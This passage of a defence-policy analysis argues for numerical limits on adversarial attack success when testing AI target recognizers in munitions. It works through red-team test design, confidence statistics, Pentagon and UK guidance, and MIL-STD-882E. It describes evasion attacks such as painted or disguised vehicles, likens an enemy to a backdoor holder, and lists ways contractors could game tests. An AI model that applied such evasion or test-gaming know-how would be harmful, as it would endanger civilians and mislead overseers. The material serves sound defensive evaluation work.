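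The planned Autonomous Warfare Command adds to the pressure for speed. Vincent reports that a November 30 memo sets a January 7 deadline for sending President Trump a nominee to lead it. The memo describes a mission to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange", meaning that the enemy's losses should cost more than one's own. The mission statement does not mention testing, though a one-page planning memo might easily leave it out.

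The command's goal of winning the cost exchange is a good argument for evasion tests. If a munition costs $20,000 and hits 99% of plain trucks, each hit costs about $20,200. If paint halves the hit rate, each hit costs about $40,000, and the enemy may have spent only a few hundred dollars on the paint. The command would want to know this before ordering 10,000 munitions.

Section 904 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, however, requires the department to request enough money each year for the operational test office to fulfill its duties, including money for contracts with federally funded research centers such as the Institute for Defense Analyses. The provision protects the office's general capacity but does not specify the content of its tests, and the department decides how much money is enough. Warren and Norcross argue that the department is not meeting these requirements.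 They add that it had not carried out any of the 13 recommendations in a December 2025 GAO report on weapons testing, which found that policies for most weapons spending largely failed to involve testers early.

### The case for testing in service

Supporters of rapid fielding can make a good argument that combat tests a weapon better than a range does. Combat shows what an enemy will actually paint on a truck, which a red team has to guess. It also supplies weather, dust and tactics that no range can reproduce, and far more firings than a test budget would allow. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) states that deployed models are certain to meet conditions missing from their training data. It cites self-driving cars, whose makers collect data from cars on the road and use them to improve the models. It also endorses an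 earlier call for the services to test continuously, including by monitoring systems during operations.

Delaying a weapon for more testing can also harm troops. If the older weapon hits 30% of trucks and the new one would hit 50% even when the enemy paints an adversarial pattern on every truck, each month that testers spend looking for a more effective pattern leaves troops worse off. The operational test office has partly accepted this reasoning and plans to use data from early releases in its evaluations.

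The argument depends on getting data back from combat. Suppose the munition misses 20% of plain trucks and 60% of painted ones, and the enemy paints one truck in ten. The overall miss rate then rises from 20% to 24%. Analysts who see only hits and misses would need about 650 firings to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at 95% confidence. If they also know which trucks were painted, ten painted trucks are enough, because five or more misses out of ten would occur about 3% of the time at the 20% rate and 83% of the time at the 60% rate. It would take about 100 firings in combat to reach ten painted trucks, while a range crew could fly ten passes in a day.

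Collecting that information is harder for a munition than for a car, because the munition usually destroys its images along with itself and the enemy may be jamming its video link. The National Academies committee warned that many forward units would not have the high-bandwidth connections that retraining normally needs. In 10 of its 28 system evaluations in fiscal 2025, the test office had too little data to fully assess performance from early fielding and early operational testing.

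An enemy commander who has found a pattern that defeats the munition might also save it for a major offensive, just as an attacker with a backdoor would keep the trigger hidden. Service data include only the attacks the enemy has already used. A red team can look for the ones the enemy is saving, although it will miss some.

The case for early fielding is strongest for attacks that hide a target, since a miss wastes a munition and the unit can fire another. It is much weaker for attacks that make a bus look like a tank, because the first failure could kill the passengers. An enemy might also cause such accidents deliberately, and DefenseScoop reports that Senator Gallego's letter connects this danger with "hastily fielded systems". A program in a hurry could first test attacks that create false targets, field the munition for use only in areas without civilian traffic, and keep testing patterns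 that hide trucks as early firings supply new patterns.

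## Why the guidance prescribes procedures and not numbers

The main guidance documents may require programs to analyze adversarial attacks, test against them or report the results, but none sets a maximum success rate for attacks on an AI-enabled weapon. The table shows the results of the five checks for each document.

| Document | Binds a named office | Names the threat | Prescribes a test | Sets a pass mark | Stops a system that fails |
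|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST list of attacks | No | Yes, in the most detail | No | No | No |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes | Yes, without a threat model | Only against each program's requirements and "adaptive adversaries" | No; thresholds are a research goal | Reviewers can refuse approval if the weapon needs review |
| Responsible AI Pathway and Toolkit | Pathway yes, Toolkit no | Yes, in the Toolkit | Toolkit asks whether the team tested | Team chooses its own | No |
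| Operational test manuals | Yes | Yes, including evasion and poisoning | Yes, but testers choose the method | Program chooses its own | Not automatically |
| Developmental guidebooks | No | Partly | Advice only | No | No |
| Developmental cyber manual | Yes | Poisoning and extraction, but not evasion | Yes | No | Program manager decides |
| CDAO test frameworks | No | Only in the operational framework | Advice only | No | No |
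| JSP 936 | Yes | Yes, including misleading inputs | Threat analysis; tests mainly for adapted civilian products | Risk owner accepts a target | Yes, if officials judge the risk unacceptable |
| NATO's AI strategies | Only NATO's own bodies | In general terms | No | No | No |
| European Defence Agency white paper | No | Yes | Advice only | No | No |

The pass-mark column contains no figures, but the documents differ in the other columns. The American manual requires a US program to try evasion attacks on the invented munition, but the program could still field it even if most of the attacks succeeded. Under JSP 936, a British project has to withdraw a weapon that behaves outside acceptable bounds, though it could set those bounds without ever attacking the recognizer. A ministry that combined the American test with the British withdrawal rule would have a fairly strong requirement, but it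 would still need a figure for the pass mark.

Several documents leave the required performance figures to people closer to the weapon. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 lists "robustness against adversarial inputs" with accuracy, precision and recall as a measure of model performance. It also allows developers to repeat training until the model reaches the performance figures from the requirements process. The Department therefore expected programs to have numbers, but the manual supplies none.

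Officials could give six reasons for prescribing procedures and not numbers. Most are good reasons not to set a single number for every weapon, but poor reasons not to set a number for a particular weapon, attacker and period.

### A figure needs an attacker and a date

An attack success rate applies only to the model and attacker tested, so a rule that "no more than 10% of attacks may succeed" is meaningless until someone specifies the attacker. If the contractor were responsible for specifying the attacker, it would be tempted to choose a weak one.

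A number won't work by itself, but a program can attach one to a threat model. Jamming test reports already do this, and their figures are useful even though a stronger jammer would do more damage. For a recognizer, testers could report how often attacks succeed after 100 queries to the model, after 10,000, and with full access to it.

Attacks also improve after the test, so no figure stays valid forever. Suppose the enemy has a 10% chance each month of finding a new pattern that works. A test result would then have a 73% chance of still holding after three months (0.9^3), but only a 28% chance after a year (0.9^12). Nobody knows the real monthly chance, so any expiry date is partly a guess, but setting one is safer than letting officials cite the result for the life of the weapon.

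### What no test can promise

Known defenses give no guarantee against a realistic physical attack, such as a painted roof. This is the most serious of the six reasons because it rules out a worst-case limit for any weapon. For example, no test can show that the best possible paint would hide at most 5% of trucks, since testers can never know that they have found that paint.

But a pass mark doesn't have to be a guarantee. Buyers accept a reliability figure from 299 flights, knowing that a munition slightly worse than the requirement would pass nearly 5% of the time. A limit on attack success can be based on the same kind of evidence, as long as nobody assumes it covers every possible attack.

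Test results can justify rejecting a weapon much more strongly than clearing it. If a red team hides 40 out of 100 trucks from the munition, the weakness is real, but if it hides none, a more skilled team might still succeed. A program should therefore treat a failed test as a finding about the weapon, and a passed test as permission to use it for a limited time.

Drafters may also fear setting a limit that no product can meet, which is realistic given how far ordinary patches lowered detectors' scores in DARPA's tests. If no product met the limit, the program would have to cancel the weapon, relax the limit or ask for a waiver, all of which are embarrassing. But a commander would want to know that every available munition fails, and might never find out if the program set no limit.

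### Different weapons need different limits

A munition for empty country and a gun that defends a crowded port should not have the same limit. Programs can, however, work out a limit from a weapon's mission. In the earlier comparison, the new munition hit 95% of plain trucks and the older one hit 70% of all trucks, painted or not. Let a be the share of otherwise successful attacks that paint defeats. If the enemy paints every truck, the two munitions are equal when

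0.95(1 − a) = 0.70,

which gives a of about 26%. Above that rate, the army would do better to keep the older munition. If the enemy paints only half its trucks, the limit rises to about 53%.

Attacks that make a civilian vehicle look like a target need a separate calculation. Suppose an army fires 1,000 munitions, and in 2% of flights the enemy has placed a disguised bus in view. If the disguise works at a rate of a, the munitions would hit 20a buses on average, so a would have to be 5% or less to keep the expected number at one or below. Arithmetic can't settle the legal and moral question of whether an army may accept even one, but the commander would know how many buses the army should expect to hit under a given limit.

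These limits apply to the whole strike, not to the model's score on still images. CNAS (2025) recommends that program offices, testers and operators keep revising their measures together, because technical scores may not match performance in operations. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers "quantified risks, and task-based certifications". A task-based certificate could suit the munition well. It might allow strikes on trucks in roadless country, with a 25% limit on paint that hides them, and forbid strikes near traffic until the munition had also passed the test with disguised buses.

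### Secrecy and discretion

An enemy would learn more from a program's threat model than from a published limit. A limit of 25% might give the enemy a figure to beat and would reveal that some disguises may work, but paint is cheap, and the enemy would probably try it anyway. If the program had tested paint and netting but not heated panels, an enemy who read the threat model would know to try heated panels first.

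This is a good reason to keep the details secret, but programs can do that and still set a numerical limit. Manual 5000.101 already applies to systems under special access controls, which are among the Pentagon's strictest secrecy rules. The department could publish the form a limit must take and keep each program's figures in a classified annex. Some programs may already have such figures.

Officials also want room for judgment. Just Security describes a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the United Nations defended the vagueness of "appropriate levels of human judgment", arguing that the right level changes with the environment. The same argument applies to robustness, and it underlies the UK's choice to leave robustness targets to risk owners. But the argument is weaker for robustness, because a tester can count the painted trucks that a munition missed, while human judgment has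 no obvious unit.

Officials would keep this discretion even if a limit were set before the test. They could still field a munition that failed if troops needed it badly enough, but they would have to sign a waiver stating the measured rate. That requirement is probably the main drawback of a numerical limit for officials and its main benefit for everyone else.

Outside overseers have not asked for numbers either. In the June letter about rewriting Directive 3000.09, Gallego (2026) put six questions to the department, including how it would balance rapid adoption against manipulation "designed specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm". He did not ask for a maximum rate. The Senate committee's draft defense bill would require weapons to be "sufficiently robust to minimize failures", according to the Arms Control Association, and the House version leaves more to the Pentagon. The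 Senate draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Programs could use those records to estimate how often enemies attack a recognizer, the figure missing from the calculations above.

### Sixty attempts without a success

Suppose a red team makes 60 independent attempts to fool the recognizer and none succeeds. As with the 299 trials, setting the chance of this result, (1 − a)^60, equal to 5% gives the highest attack success rate a that is still consistent with it at 95% confidence:

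a = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

The testers can therefore report that the rate is below about 4.9% for that team, method and amount of effort. A team with twice as much time, or with a copy of the model, would need its own 60 attempts.

Repeated passes over one pattern do not count as separate attempts. If the 60 flights covered only six patterns, and each pattern either always works or never does, the limit becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39%.

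The 4.9% is also an average across the team's patterns. At that rate, an enemy who tried 20 new patterns would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that worked (1 − 0.951^20). A program concerned about such an enemy should let the red team search freely, then measure how well its best pattern works on new flights.

Allowing no successful attacks is hard on contractors, since a recognizer with a true attack success rate of 2% would pass only 30% of the time. If the test instead made 93 attempts and allowed one success, the testers could still claim a rate below 5% at 95% confidence, and the same recognizer would pass 44% of the time.

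### A requirement that a program could use

The draft below applies both limits to the munition. The figures are illustrative, and a real program would need to justify its own.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker has recovered an unexploded munition and can run its recognizer, but cannot alter other munitions. The attacker can change the outside of vehicles with paint, panels or netting. |
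| Effort | A government red team of four, independent of the program, has six weeks and 10,000 runs of the recognizer. It produces 60 designs to hide trucks and 60 to make civilian vehicles look like targets, each from a separate search. |
| Attempt | One flight over one disguised vehicle, with a different design and location each time. An attempt counts only if the munition handles the same vehicle correctly without the disguise, in the same place and light. |
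| Maximum success rate | Hiding a truck: below 25%, so at most 9 of 60 attempts may succeed. Creating a false target: below 5%, so none of 60 may succeed. |
| Confidence | 95% for each limit. |
| Expiry | Six months after the last flight, or as soon as developers change the model or intelligence staff confirm a new enemy disguise that the test did not cover. |
| Failure | The service must not field the munition until it passes again against new designs. An official outside the program may waive this in writing, stating the measured rate. |

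The first limit allows at most nine successes, because a munition with a true rate of 25% would have nine or fewer only about 4.5% of the time. The whole test takes 240 flights, since each vehicle needs one with its disguise and one without. A crew making 40 flights a day would need six days, plus time to fit the disguises.

A contractor or a hurried program office could still game this requirement. The simplest way is to supply a weak red team that spends its six weeks making 60 poor designs. Requiring the team to first defeat a recognizer with known weaknesses would help, much as DARPA's "test dummies" let evaluators practice. The team could also produce near-copies of a few designs and claim that each came from a separate search, so an outside reviewer would need to see how the team made them.

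The rule about which attempts count stops testers from crediting an attack for trucks that the munition would have missed anyway, but it creates another loophole. A poor recognizer that finds only the easiest trucks would face only easy attempts. To prevent this, the program needs a separate requirement for finding undisguised trucks. It should also set both attack limits, because a contractor could meet one alone by adjusting the recognizer's threshold while doing worse on the other.

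Retesting can also let a bad weapon through. A recognizer with a true false-target rate of 5% should fail, but it would pass a single test 4.6% of the time. If the contractor makes a trivial change after each failure and tries five times, the chance of at least one pass rises to 21%. The program should therefore report every test, including the failures, and ask for a larger sample after each failure. It would also need someone outside the program to decide when a result no longer applies, since a manager facing another six weeks of testing could call a retrained model a minor update.

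### Numbers in safety engineering

Hardware requirements often include a reliability figure, because engineers can estimate how fast a part fails under stated conditions. *MIL-STD-882E*, the Department of Defense's standard for system safety, also puts numbers on accidents. It grades an accident's severity from "negligible", with less than $100,000 of damage and no lost workday, to "catastrophic", which includes any death or a loss of at least $10 million. It grades probability from "frequent" to "improbable", which generally means a chance of less than one in a million. A matrix combines the two grades into a risk level of high, serious, medium or low.

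The matrix allows high risks. An official with the right authority must accept any risk before people face it, and if the risk is high or serious, a representative of the users must agree before the official accepts it. A number in this system determines how much attention a hazard gets. A waiver for a munition that failed the draft requirement would work in much the same way.

NDIA conference slides on the previous edition of the standard describe the numbers as "Done by committee (like a camel)". The one-in-a-million figure came from the munitions world and was chosen because it seemed unapproachable. This weakens the argument that officials must understand adversarial attack thoroughly before they choose a limit. A somewhat arbitrary limit can still be useful, because programs that share it can compare their results.

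The probability grades, however, do not apply well to adversarial attack. Testers would need about three million trials without a failure to show a rate below one in a million at 95% confidence. Engineers can avoid running that many trials by combining safeguards. If two safeguards each fail once in a thousand times, and independently, both fail together once in a million times. But an enemy can cause failures that are not independent. A pattern that makes the recognizer report a bus as a tank also puts the word "tank" on the operator's screen, so the operator is more likely to make the same mistake.

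The severity grades work for only some attacks. A munition that hits a bus and kills a passenger would count as catastrophic. One that misses a painted tank and lands in an empty field would count as negligible, because the loss is perhaps $20,000, although the tank may go on to kill soldiers. The standard's 2012 text also defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional harm. The army did not intend to hit the bus, but the enemy did, so a safety engineer could reasonably wonder whether an enemy's deliberate act belongs in the analysis.

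For software, the Department of Defense largely avoids using probabilities. The standard says that the failure probability of a software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. Instead, it sets the required amount of analysis and testing by combining the severity of a mishap with the degree of control the software has. If the munition attacks without anyone able to intervene, its software falls in the top grade, and the program must analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code and carry out in-depth safety testing. If an operator has to complete each attack and the system has independent safeguards, the program can skip the code analysis. So the standard with the Pentagon's best-known safety numbers also relies on procedures for software, which is good support for the approach in the AI guidance.

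But under the standard, a program that skips the tasks for the top grade must record the software's contribution as a high risk. The program manager must then document a decision either to pay for the work or to prepare a formal acceptance of the risk. The AI guidance has no comparable rule, so a program that never tests painted buses does not have to record them as a high risk, and its manager can benefit from not knowing whether they are one.

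The standard's order of preference for fixes is also worth borrowing. Designing out a hazard comes first, and training and procedures come last. For mishaps that could kill or seriously injure people, programs should avoid relying on warnings, training and procedures alone. By this reasoning, relying on the operator to recognize a disguised bus is a weak defense, and limiting the munition to areas without buses ranks higher.

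Some of the standard's advice would need work, since reading the code that runs a recognizer, for instance, reveals little about which patterns fool it. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), an MIT thesis, proposes an alternative matrix that replaces probability with how effective the safeguards are. This would suit adversarial attack better, because a program can test how well a second sensor works on a painted bus without knowing how often the enemy will paint one.

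The standard already covers the munition. Programs must assess hazards from AI and autonomous weapons as part of system safety, according to AcqNotes, a reference site on defense acquisition. The department may also be ready to change the standard. DeLuca reported in 2024 that a Pentagon working group would recommend whether to revise it, cancel it in favor of a non-government one, or replace parts of it. A revision could add tasks for adversarial attack and keep the rule that undone work counts as a high risk.

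### Arguing the case instead of scoring it

In claims-based assurance, a program explains, with evidence, why people should trust a system. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for the Pentagon. The parts that matter most for attack tests are that the program states its claims, collects evidence for them, and has reviewers accept or reject the resulting argument, called an assurance case. The main claim is that the system, used within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks".

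For the munition, one supporting claim might be that disguises will rarely make it attack a civilian vehicle. The evidence could include the 60 failed attempts, a test of the operator, and a map of the areas where the munition may fly. A good reviewer would ask what reason there is to think the red team's designs resemble what the enemy might use, and what happens if the operator trusts the recognizer too much. A reviewer who saw only a score of 4.9% would not be prompted to ask either question.

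The approach also helps with weaknesses that no single specialist team covers. Kapusta and colleagues describe a cyber team that looks for familiar software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both could approve the robot even though a patch in front of its camera would make it move dangerously. With a single assurance case, somebody has to connect the two reviews and might notice that nobody has tested the camera.

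The framework deliberately prescribes no acceptable level of performance or risk, no particular test methods and no specific roles, which is a weakness for buyers who want a firm standard. The developers set the protocols and criteria by which others judge their case, so they could define the scope to exclude painted vehicles, choose evidence that supports their claims, and name sympathetic reviewers. Even honest developers might do this, because people who have spent three years on a munition tend to find the evidence in its favor convincing.

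Reasoned arguments are also harder to compare than numbers. Two contractors could each submit 200 pages on robustness, and a buyer with no machine-learning specialist might prefer the better-written submission. Kapusta and colleagues aim to make fielding faster as well as more rigorous, so reviewers may be under pressure to accept a plausible case quickly. Kapusta and colleagues also acknowledge that programs need more detail before they can apply the process.

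These problems are reasons to include a number in the argument. If the program had to state its maximum acceptable attack success rate when it first wrote the claim, the developers could not adjust the claim to fit the result. An independent red team could also write a short case against the weapon, listing every disguise that worked, for reviewers to read alongside the developers' case. The framework already requires reassessment at regular intervals and after major changes, so a limit with an expiry date would fit it.

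A different Pentagon proposal does produce a measurement, but of the development process. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) describes a "trustworthiness metric" developed in support of the developmental test office. Testers fill in checklists about how a team built its system. The requirements checklist has 14 items, and its cybersecurity item mentions access controls, firewalls and intrusion detection. No item covers inputs that an enemy designs to fool the model, so a target recognizer could do well on this checklist and still miss trucks painted to deceive it.

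Under the metric, a poor answer leads to more testing, which would be very useful for attack tests. For instance, if a team has not defined the limits of its hardware, Pomales and Charnetzki advise testers to run the hardware until it fails. Similarly, if a program has set no maximum attack success rate, the red team could keep working until it found a disguise that reliably defeated the munition, then report how many days, queries and painted trucks it had needed.
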